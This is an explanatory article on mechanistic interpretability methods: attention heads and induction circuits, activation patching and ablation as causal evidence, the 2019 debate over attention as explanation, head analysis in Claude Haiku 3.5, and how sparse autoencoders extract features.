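# Sparse autoencoder features, activation steering and attention analysis as causal evidence about language models

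## Attention, activations and causal evidence in a transformer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. Most current ones are transformers, which pass lists of numbers through a stack of layers. Anyone with the model's weights can record these numbers, but the numbers alone do not explain why the model wrote one word and not another. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain this by studying the model's internals. Researchers look at which earlier words fed into a prediction (attention analysis), break the internal numbers into parts with a readable meaning (often with a sparse autoencoder, a small network built for the purpose), and change the numbers during a run to see whether the output changes. They usually conclude that some part of the model caused some part of the output.

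### One prompt through the model

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the prompt "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", where "sat" is a good continuation. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. This prompt has nine, counting the full stop. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, its embedding, with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one.

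Each token position has a running sum called the residual stream. It starts as the embedding, and every layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and layers affect one another only through what they add to it. The vector of numbers at a given layer and position is called an activation.

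A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between positions, with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which work on each position separately. An MLP layer multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to the results, and multiplies by a second matrix to get a vector of the right size to add back. The intermediate values are the model's neurons. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

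After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at the last position into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A further step converts the logits into probabilities. Experimenters often track the difference between two logits, such as the logit of "sat" minus that of "slept". Because the final vector is a sum of the components' outputs, they can also calculate how much each component directly added to a logit, apart from a rescaling just before the unembedding. This calculation leaves out any effect a component had by changing the input of later layers.

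### What an attention head computes

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel and add their outputs independently. Write xᵢ for the residual stream at position i. A head uses three matrices to make a query qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, a key kᵢ = W_K xᵢ and a value vᵢ = W_V xᵢ at every position, and then proceeds in three steps:

- score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors
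- weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) divided by the sum of exp(score(i, m)) over all positions m up to and including i
- output(i) = W_O times the sum over j of weight(i, j) vⱼ

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) explains that dividing by √d keeps the gradients that drive training from vanishing. The second step applies the softmax function to the resulting scores, producing weights that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern. If three positions have scores of 4, 1 and 1, their weights are about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, and raising any one score lowers the weights of the other two.

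Substituting the definitions shows that a head has two separable parts. The score equals xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ / √d, so the only weights that determine how well two positions match are in the product W_Qᵀ W_K, called the QK circuit. When the head attends to position j, it copies W_O W_V xⱼ from there, and the product W_O W_V is called the OV circuit. Elhage and colleagues separate the two with a thought experiment in which the model runs once to record all attention patterns, then runs again with those patterns frozen. In a model that has only attention layers, this makes the logits a linear function of the input tokens, which is far easier to analyse.

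However, a run with frozen attention patterns does not show what produced those patterns. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) froze attention to trace how a model completed the invented acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" had almost no traced influence on the answer. They guess that it acted mainly by changing where heads attended, which their method leaves out.

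### Induction heads

Two attention heads in different layers are enough to continue the cat prompt. With tokens numbered from one, "cat" is at positions 2 and 9, and the first "sat" is at position 3.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at position 3 attends to position 2. Its OV circuit adds a trace of "cat" to the residual stream at "sat".
2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query at position 9 from the current token, "cat". The key at position 3 comes partly from the trace, so query and key match and the score is high.
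3. The induction head attends from position 9 to position 3, and its OV circuit copies "sat" toward the output, raising that token's logit.

Induction heads follow the general rule [A][B] … [A] → [B], meaning that if B followed A earlier in the text, B becomes more likely when A appears again. The rule works for repeated sequences of random tokens, so it does not depend on which words usually go together. Researchers use such sequences to find induction heads by measuring the average attention weight a head gives, from each token in the second copy, to the token that came after it in the first copy.

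Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better as it gets more text. They called their evidence causal for small models and mainly correlational for large ones. Later experiments have provided some of the missing causal evidence by removing induction heads from larger models. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models of 7 to 9 billion parameters 500 words in random order, followed by a repeat of one of them. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the probability of the word that had followed the repeated word in the list fell from 0.0042 with one induction head removed to 0.0002 with a hundred removed. Removing a hundred other heads usually raised this probability. Llama hardly tended to predict that word even with no heads removed. In *A circuit for predicting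 hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing the induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on a synthetic sequence task, while a 3-billion-parameter model stayed somewhat above chance.

There is also evidence for the upstream half of the circuit, but it is less consistent. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that removing eight previous-token heads from Pythia 1B cut its accuracy on repeated sequences from 4.05% to zero, while removing random heads left it at 4.40%. In a third model, OLMoE, removing random heads also eliminated most of the accuracy (from 4.80% to 1.30%), so the comparison is much weaker evidence for that model.

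Induction is only part of in-context learning. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. Removing function-vector heads harmed learning from a few examples more than removing induction heads did, although induction heads mattered more for the general improvement in prediction as a text gets longer.

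### Features, provisionally

A trace of "cat" in the activations must take some numerical form, and the usual hypothesis is that it is a direction in activation space. For now, a feature means a direction that represents a concept. Its strength at a token is how far the token's activation extends along that direction.

Single neurons would be a simpler unit, but they are often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron is active for several unrelated concepts. Ameisen and colleagues give the common explanation, called superposition, that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many neurons. Whether a direction represents the concept in its label is a separate, empirical question.

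### Observing and intervening

Suppose an activation h is high whenever a model refuses a request. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to illustrate computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The lowest rung is association, which here means that P(refusal | h) differs from P(refusal), so knowing h helps predict refusal. But an earlier layer might write to h and also produce the refusal by another route. In that case, h would predict refusal perfectly without contributing to it.

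The next rung is intervention, for which Pearl introduced the do-operator. P(refusal | do(h := h′)) is the probability of refusal when an experimenter sets the activation to h′, whatever the earlier layers computed, and lets the rest of the model run. If this differs from the probability without the intervention, changing h changes how often the model refuses on the prompts tested. This does not show that h is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect would hold for a new kind of prompt.

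Questions on the top rung concern a single case, such as whether the model would have refused this prompt if h had been different. A doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient, but a transformer's forward pass is deterministic, so a researcher can run the same prompt twice and change one number. The answer still depends on what else stays fixed during the second run, and Joshi and colleagues point out that a counterfactual claim has to specify this.

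### Ablation and patching

The bluntest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, but zero is not an inherently neutral activation value, and the rest of the model may never receive it in normal use. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average output over a dataset, which is usually less disruptive.

Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The model's activations encode that the text is English, that it concerns a landmark, and that it asks for a location. To find where the model handles the landmark, one runs "The Louvre is in", saves an activation, and inserts it at the same place in the Colosseum run. A shift toward "Paris" means the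 activation carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. To find where the model handles the prompt's language, one would instead take the activation from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence. Patching does not detect components that work the same way for both prompts.

The direction of a patch determines whether it tests necessity or sufficiency. Noising puts an activation from an altered prompt into the original run to test whether the original activation was *necessary* to keep the behaviour. Denoising does the reverse to test whether the original activation is *sufficient* to bring the behaviour back. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, interprets a switch from "Rome" to "Paris" as showing that the patched activation is sufficient to produce "Paris" in the context of the target prompt. A late activation can restore an answer by itself because it already contains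 the results of every layer before it, so sufficiency is compatible with a long chain of earlier causes.

### Two paths to the same word

Suppose two induction heads, A and B, both copy "sat" in the cat prompt. Each adds 4 to the logit for "sat", and the model outputs "sat" whenever the total is at least 3. Removing A lowers the total from 8 to 4, so the output is still "sat", although A had supplied half of the logit. An experimenter who records only the top word would wrongly conclude that A contributed nothing. Measuring the logit would reveal A's contribution here, but not if A and B both fed a later neuron that reaches its maximum with input from either head alone.

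In the opposite case, the threshold is 6, so both heads are needed. The altered prompt is "The dog sat on the mat. The cat", which has no earlier "cat" for either head to match.

| Run | One head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | "sat" | "sat" |
| Original prompt, A noised | "sat" | another word |
| Original prompt, A and B noised | another word | another word |
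| Altered prompt | another word | another word |
| Altered prompt, A denoised | "sat" | another word |
| Altered prompt, A and B denoised | "sat" | "sat" |

Heimersheim and Nanda call these arrangements OR and AND gates. Noising heads one at a time misses both heads in an OR gate, and denoising them one at a time misses both heads in an AND gate.

### Mediation and compensation

Causal mediation analysis describes the same difficulty in general terms. It splits the *total effect* of a change in the prompt into an *indirect effect*, which passes through a chosen component (the mediator), and a *direct effect*, which bypasses it. A transformer always has a path for direct effects because the residual stream carries earlier results past every component.

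*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that noising and denoising measure different quantities. A component's noising effect equals its denoising effect plus an interaction term, which measures how far the component's influence depends on what the rest of the model is doing. If we score "sat" as 1 and any other word as 0 in the table, head A in the OR case has a denoising effect of 1, an interaction of −1 and a noising effect of 0. In the AND case, the three values are 0, 1 and 1.

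Restoring and corrupting the same head can give very different results in a real model. A much-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. If the text introduces John and Mary and then has John giving away some milk, the circuit supplies "Mary" as the person who receives it. Its name mover heads copy the right name to the output. Restoring the strongest of these heads in a run on an altered prompt raised the logit difference by 2.575, while corrupting it in a normal run lowered the difference by only 0.294. Across all heads, the importance rankings from the two methods correlated at 0.919 when the altered prompts only swapped the names, but at 0.509 when they used entirely different names.

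Redundancy of this sort exists before any intervention, but other components may also compensate for a removal by changing what they contribute. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes how ablating one attention layer leads another to make up for part of the lost effect, even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and might have explained the robustness. Heimersheim and Nanda put the recovered share at about 0.7, so an ablation would show only about 0.3 of the removed component's contribution. In the GPT-2 circuit, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found a backup head whose effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 after the name movers were removed. Three other heads that earlier work had labelled as backups had about the same effect with or without the name movers.

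Deleting an attention head can lower a logit by less than the head added to it. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose that a later neuron, which they call a counterweight, always cancels part of what the head writes. This is a simpler explanation than a backup component that switches on when the head is deleted. If a head adds 3 to a logit and the counterweight subtracts a third of that, the net gain is 2, so deleting the head lowers the logit by 2 instead of 3. They tested this by gradually varying the signal in a few key neurons in four models that were judging statements true or false. Of 81 downstream directions, 68 responded in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those were counterweights. A backup that switched on at some threshold would have produced a bend in the response. The proportional rule held only within the normal range of activations, and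 they had chosen the directions for their connection to words for truth and falsity, so the share of counterweights may not be typical.

### Three questions for any method

Reading an attention pattern changes nothing in the model, so it shows only an association. When an experimenter does intervene, the replacement value matters as much as the location. Ahmad and colleagues describe zeros, averages and values from another prompt as different doses of one disturbance, and the experimenter usually has not measured the dose.

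The effect measured by activation patching depends on which other components are held fixed. If head A feeds head B and a researcher patches A, B normally recomputes from the altered input, so the result includes A's effect through B. Holding B at its original output removes that route. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, compare these two designs to total and controlled direct effects, respectively, in causal analysis. A related technique, path patching, lets a change reach only one chosen downstream component. Researchers can use it to tell whether A works through B or acts on the output directly while B merely amplifies the effect.

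Patching one head at a time generally cannot show whether that head's measured effect would stay the same if another head changed. Kadu and colleagues compared this method with patching both sites at once, running 185 tests in three models. In 171 of them, the interaction they expected from the connection between the sites was over ten times more visible, in mean square, with the joint patch. They also checked one link of the GPT-2 circuit directly and found that changing an upstream head altered a name mover's effect by a median of 2.62% of its typical size. The single-head measurement therefore held for that link, though they treat this result as exploratory. Joshi and colleagues examined the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them.

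## What attention patterns show and what they leave out

An attention map shows one head's attention pattern, usually as a grid with a row for each query position and a column for each token the head can attend to. The darker a cell, the larger the weight. The map leaves out the queries and keys that produced the weights, so it doesn't explain why the head attended to a token. It also leaves out the value vectors, so it doesn't show what the head copied from that token or how the copy affected the output. The map alone therefore can't establish that the model wrote a word mostly because of the token with the darkest cell, though people easily read it that way because each row sums to one.

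### How a small weight can carry the whole effect

Suppose a head has scores of 2, 0 and 0 for three tokens, which softmax turns into weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Suppose also that the second token's value, copied at full weight, would add 10 to the answer's logit, while the other two values would add nothing. The head then adds about 0.11 × 10, or 1.1, to the logit, all of it from a token with about a tenth of the attention.

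The first token supplies no content, but the attention it takes weakens the second token's contribution. If an experimenter sets the first token's weight to zero and rescales the others to sum to one, they rise to 0.5 each, and the head's contribution goes up from 1.1 to 5. An experiment that changes attention weights therefore measures the combined effect of losing one token's content and giving all the others more weight.

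Something close to this example is common in large models, where many heads give most of their attention to one token, called an attention sink. It is typically the first token in the text, whatever that token is. The usual explanation is that a head's attention weights must sum to one even when the head has nothing to add, and weight on a token with a tiny value vector has little effect on the output. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that the sink's value vector was 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one in the same head. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), a single head trained to output nothing for flagged tokens and reproduce all others developed a sink with a value close to zero. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a modified softmax that lets the weights sum to less than one. This change cut attention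 to the first token from 65% to 3.3%, as one would expect if the sink existed mainly to absorb unused weight.

One remedy is to multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) also multiplies by the effect of patching the head, so a token counts as important only if the head copies a lot from it and also changes the answer. This removes sinks from the ranking, but it doesn't show how a token's value vector affected the answer, because a long vector can point in a direction that is unrelated to the answer or works against it.

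*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a model that fills in a grid of digits under constraints like those of Sudoku. Some of its heads attend to digits already placed in a particular block of rows or columns and lower the logits of those digits, which the rules no longer allow there. Mean ablation of one such head raised the suppressed logits by 1.43, while control logits fell by 0.17. From the attention map alone, a reader might guess that these heads copy the digits to the output, as an induction head would.

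### The dispute of 2019

Researchers argued over attention maps before transformers dominated the field. The argument was mostly about recurrent networks, which read a text word by word in both directions and produced a vector (the hidden state) for each word. An attention layer took a weighted average of the hidden states, and a classifier used the average to decide, for example, whether a film review was positive. Papers often printed the weights as a heat map over the words and presented the map as the reason for the decision.

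Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested two consequences of the idea that attention weights explain a model's predictions. If they do, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

The first test compared attention with the gradient (how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input) and with the change in output after deleting the word. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Between attention and gradients, τ was about 0.37 on film reviews and only 0.08 to 0.13 on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. With a simpler encoder that processed each word separately, it rose to about 0.65 on both.

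The second test kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. The new weights were either a random shuffle of the originals or as different from them as possible without moving the output by more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitutes highlighted "was", yet the model gave the same score of 0.01 both times. Such substitutes were easy to find for most datasets. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital records, where moving attention in positive cases did change the prediction, probably because a few words determine those cases.

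In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set chosen attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest. Removing the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, so the weights were informative to some degree. In one of the four datasets, 8.7% of documents changed label only when the top sentence was removed, and 1.3% only when the random sentence was removed. But across all four datasets, 84% to 90% of documents kept their label under either removal, even though the models usually attended to ten sentences or fewer.

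They then removed items in order of attention until the decision changed, and did the same in order of gradient. In every model with an encoder that mixed information between words, the gradient order changed the decision with fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

Both papers point to the encoder as a possible cause, because a recurrent network can spread the evidence from one telling word over the hidden states of many others. If every hidden state already points toward "negative", almost any weighted average of them will too, so the weights can change freely without affecting the output. The weight on a position is then a poor guide to how much the *word* there matters.

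Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. A classifier that reduces a 179-word review to one number leaves plenty of room for such a search. They also argued that the existence of a second explanation does not make the first one false. Their reply included four experiments:

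- They forced all weights to be equal. On two news datasets this hardly affected accuracy, with the F1 score falling only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them. Attention did so little on these datasets that they were useless for settling the question.
- They retrained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. It was stable for some datasets, but for negative diabetes cases it varied so much that the earlier substitutes looked less remarkable.
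- They gave the weights to a simpler network that saw each word in isolation. On film reviews its F1 score was 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with those of the recurrent model, so the original weights carried real information about which words mattered.
- They trained whole new models to match the original predictions while attending elsewhere. This worked, though the weights diverged less than in the earlier search. When the simpler network used these weights for film reviews, its score fell to 0.700. On one medical dataset, however, they worked as well as the originals.

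Wiegreffe and Pinter's fourth experiment confirmed the central observation of the paper they were criticising, that a trained model can reach nearly the same predictions with considerably different attention. They concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one wants from an explanation. A *plausible* explanation makes sense to a person, and a *faithful* one describes what the model did. They used their results to defend attention maps as plausible and partly informative, but warned against treating a map as the only faithful account.

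In response, *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why anyone should use attention to measure the importance of input words when saliency methods such as gradients exist for that purpose. Other researchers began to intervene on whole attention heads, and Kadem and Zheng trace head ablation to this dispute.

### Attention against interventions in transformers

The 2019 results do not automatically apply to transformers, which have many heads in many layers, but the problem with the encoder does. After the first layer, the residual stream at a position contains information from other positions, so an attention weight on that position applies to whatever information earlier layers have moved there, not just to the token itself.

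*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) compares attention with patching in a two-layer transformer trained to tell whether an elliptic curve has rank 0 or 1. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank measures how plentiful its rational solutions are. The input was a list of 128 numbers, a₁ to a₁₂₈, called Frobenius traces. For most primes p, aₚ reflects how many solutions the equation has modulo p, and the traces at prime positions determine the rest. The model classified about 99% of curves correctly.

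Konda patched the residual stream from a run on a rank-0 curve into a run on a rank-1 curve, one position at a time, and measured how much of the difference in output each patch restored. The table compares each position's average restoration over 200 pairs of curves with the attention that position received from one head in the first layer.

| Position | Share of output difference restored | Attention weight |
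|---|---|---|
| a₃₁ | 0.034 | under 0.01 |
| a₁₃ | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| a₁₉ | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| a₇ | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| a₁₁ | under 0.01 | 0.101 |

The position with the largest patching effect received almost no attention from this head, while a₁₁ received the most attention of the five and had little effect. Three of the ten positions with the largest effects were not prime and received negligible attention. The maps still showed the broad strategy correctly. In 50 separately trained models, 198 of 200 first-layer heads attended more to primes than to other positions, and most of the positions with large patching effects were primes.

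The two extreme rows make the mismatch look more serious than it is. Patching measures a position's effect through every head, while the attention column covers only one of the layer's four heads, so another head may have carried a₃₁. The effects are also small and close together. The comparison is good evidence against ranking positions by one head's map, as people often do, but weaker evidence about what all the heads show together.

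Another test is to alter the attention weights and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tried this with function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation). They had proposed that these tokens relay context across a sentence, in which case more attention to them should help a model use earlier text. They added a constant to the function tokens' attention scores before the softmax, in every head and layer.

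At the strongest setting, mean attention to function tokens five positions back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B (from 0.0112 to 0.0139). Each such token still received little more than 1% of the attention on average. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no reliable improvement. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens but got slightly worse beyond 40, so the net effect was about zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse, though that result comes from only two random seeds.

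Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens matter because of the information in their hidden states, and that the attention they receive is mostly a by-product. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because a uniform push in every head can help some heads and disrupt others, and these effects could cancel out to an average of zero. Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results concern tokens 40 to 90 positions away.

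The paper's second argument is that a model's loss of attention over distance does not predict how well it retrieves facts, but its figures fit the view that it does at least as well. At 80 tokens, attention had fallen by 82% in OPT-1.3B and by 90% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. OPT lost less attention and was also better at retrieval, ranking the right name above three distractors in 84.0% of trials, compared with 58.5% for LLaMA.

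### Using attention to choose heads

An attention map may help researchers decide where to intervene even if it does not establish a cause. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested this in models that answer questions about images. Earlier work ranked attention heads by how much they attended to the relevant part of an image, then compared the top heads with a single random set. Kadir and Sonntag produced twelve such rankings for Qwen3-VL-8B by varying the prompt, the images and the positions where they measured attention, and took the top 100 heads from each.

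The effect of blocking the heads' attention to the image depended heavily on how the heads were chosen. The best two sets were chosen by attention at the words of the request in prompts such as "Find the truck." Blocking these sets lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.12 on a four-way question, while blocking random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. None of the sets chosen by attention at the last token of the prompt did better than its random controls. Changing only where attention was measured replaced about half of the 100 heads.

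They also forced the heads to attend to a particular region, to see whether the answer would move to match. None of the twelve sets moved the answer reliably more than random heads did, and individual random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to +0.84. A comparison with one random set could therefore have made almost any choice of heads look good or bad. Attention did help find heads that the model needs, but it took many controls to tell the useful rankings from the useless ones.

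The overall shape of attention patterns also contains some information. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, treated the patterns of StarCoder2 models as images and trained a vision model on them. Using the patterns alone, they could predict with 55% to 70% accuracy, depending on the task, whether a completion of Java code would be correct. Removing heads identified by this analysis raised the accuracy of the completions by up to 13.6%, but removing too many made performance collapse. The predictions show only a correlation, which is weak for some tasks, but the improvement after removing heads is causal evidence that some of them were lowering accuracy.

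### Four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

The experiments above mostly test whether attention weights track importance. A more basic use of attention maps is to work out what a head does. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that Anthropic built for this purpose and applies it to heads in Claude Haiku 3.5. The tool shows a head's attention on many ordinary texts, because a head that seems to do one thing on a narrow set of prompts often behaves differently elsewhere. It also includes QK attribution, which divides an attention score among pairs of features, and a matching calculation for the OV circuit. In June 2026 the interpretability platform Neuronpedia made the tool available for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*).

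**Fuzzy induction.** Some heads in the middle layers of Haiku perform induction without needing an exact copy of the current token. In one poem, a head attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before. Rhyme is the obvious guess from the attention map, and attribution supported it by showing that a feature for the sound at the end of the current line matched a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break as an ordinary induction head would. Other heads matched words across languages, opposites, or the first items of two lists. The standard induction score misses these matches because it counts only exact repeats of a token.

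A single attention head can do several unrelated things. Earlier work had identified an early-layer head that helps to measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, the same head attended from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, which the tokenizer splits in two, and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". These three behaviours covered most of the examples that Luger and colleagues saw. When they plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions of greatest variation, each behaviour formed a separate cluster.

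Reading the attention patterns revealed all three behaviours but not their limits. The examples suggested that the head joins the two halves of any year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried every year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Neither the attention maps nor the feature attributions had shown this cutoff.

Earlier work had found that a middle-layer head attends to the correct option in multiple-choice questions. None of the texts on which it was most active contained such a question, and its attention patterns gave only a vague idea of its function. The plot that had separated the line-width head's three functions showed a single cloud of points for this head.

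The researchers made progress in understanding the head by looking at features. In multiple-choice questions, the query contained a feature for being about to give an answer, and the key contained one for the correct answer. In other kinds of text, entirely different features played similar roles, such as features for a label in a sentiment-classification task or a speaker in a dialogue. The researchers then passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up nearby. They found more features that mark content as relevant. These features are almost unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head maps them close together. The researchers' best guess is that the head has one general function, which is to find the content that the model is about to repeat. This is tentative, because they examined only a handful of examples and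 have no description precise enough to test on every text.

Another middle-layer head attended mostly between places and people, but it seemed to attend to the item that did not belong rather than the one that matched. It attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known as a Net. In sentences that Luger and colleagues then wrote themselves, the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi instead of Modrić, who had played for Real Madrid, and from "Europe" to Zambia, the only non-European country in the list.

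To test the idea, they generated 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities is foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. The head's weights explain why. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of +0.17. After the head turns the country into a query and the cities into keys, the similarity is −0.47 for the country's own cities and about zero for foreign ones. The country's own cities therefore get low scores, and softmax shifts the attention to the foreign city.

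This rule still didn't account for many of the head's examples in ordinary text. In one, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. QK attribution showed that an Ivory Coast feature in the query matched a Zambia feature at "a". The text, about a trip to Zambia, had earlier mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit. An earlier head had attended from "a" to that name and written Zambia features into the residual stream at "a". The later head was responding to those features, which could not be seen from its attention map alone.

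When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, and with Zambia's capital, Lusaka, it fell to 0.10. When they substituted each of the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27. Most of the drop therefore occurs with almost any change of country, and the gap between 0.27 and 0.08 is a smaller but more convincing measure of the part specific to Zambia. Because the swap intervenes on the prompt and measures attention, it shows what the head responds to but not how the head's output affects the next word.

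Luger and colleagues studied one pair of tokens at a time, which hides any rule that depends on competition between tokens. For example, a head could attend to one kind of token when it is present and otherwise to another, by giving the first kind a higher score. They also suspect that some behaviours are spread over several heads and make sense only when those heads are studied together, but they have no confirmed example in a real language model.

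## How a sparse autoencoder turns activations into features

Researchers have to estimate a model's features from its activations, because the model doesn't store a list of them. This was true of the Zambia features in Claude Haiku 3.5 that explained the last attention head. Researchers usually estimate features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and the features they get depend partly on how they train it.

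### Why neurons are the wrong unit

Many neurons are polysemantic, and the usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A space with n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, so any more features must overlap. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, a very large number of directions can be almost at right angles.

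Suppose a single number h stores two features as h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is zero or positive. If f₁ is 3 and f₂ is 0, then h is 3, and taking the positive part of h, which sets negative values to zero, recovers f₁ exactly. The negative part recovers f₂ in the same way when only f₂ is active. The scheme fails only when both features are active at once. If they are 3 and 2, h is 1, and f₂ seems to be absent. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show that as two features stored in one dimension become rarer, a decoder with this kind of cut-off recovers nearly all of their variance, while no linear decoder recovers more than half.

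Neurons that respond to several concepts don't prove that a model uses superposition, because they also occur when the feature directions are at right angles to each other but don't line up with individual neurons. An SAE could help with or without superposition, because it looks for directions.

### Encoding and decoding

An SAE takes one activation x and rebuilds it from a dictionary of directions, which usually has many more entries than x has numbers. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write the two steps as follows:

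- Encoder: z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)
- Decoder: x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

The vector z contains the strength of every feature on this token, and the function σ sets most of these strengths to zero. Each row of W_dec is one feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength, sums the results and adds a constant vector, b_dec. Jørgensen and Hansen treat the rows of W_dec as the features, not the columns of W_enc, because the encoder's weights also have to filter out whatever else is in the activation.

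Training minimises the loss L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z). The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S(z) measures how much of the dictionary is in use, either as the sum of feature strengths (an L1 penalty) or as the number of active features (L0). λ sets the balance between the two terms. Without the second term, an SAE could rebuild activations well by mixing many of its features on every token, and none of them would need a readable meaning.

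For example, take the activation x = (4, 0.5) and three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let the encoder use the same directions, and let b_dec be zero. The dot products of x with the three directions are 4, 0.5 and 2.8. The third value is high only because the third direction overlaps with the first, so σ has to set it to zero.

| Choice of σ | z | x̂ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
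| ReLU, no bias | (4, 0.5, 2.8) | (5.68, 2.74) | 7.84 |
| ReLU, bias of −3 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 9.25 |
| TopK, k = 1 | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 0) | 0.25 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 3 | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 0) | 0.25 |

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The bias of −3 removes the unwanted third feature but also lowers the first by 3. Larger encoder weights could make up for this, but an L1 penalty favors smaller strengths, so SAEs trained this way tend to underestimate them. TopK and JumpReLU don't change the values they keep. TopK keeps the k largest, and JumpReLU keeps every value that reaches a threshold, which training sets separately for each feature. For a weaker activation such as (2, 0.5), TopK would still keep the first feature, at 2, while JumpReLU would set all three to zero. BatchTopK, a common variant, fixes only the average number of active features across a batch, so some tokens can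 have more than others.

### From numbered directions to labels

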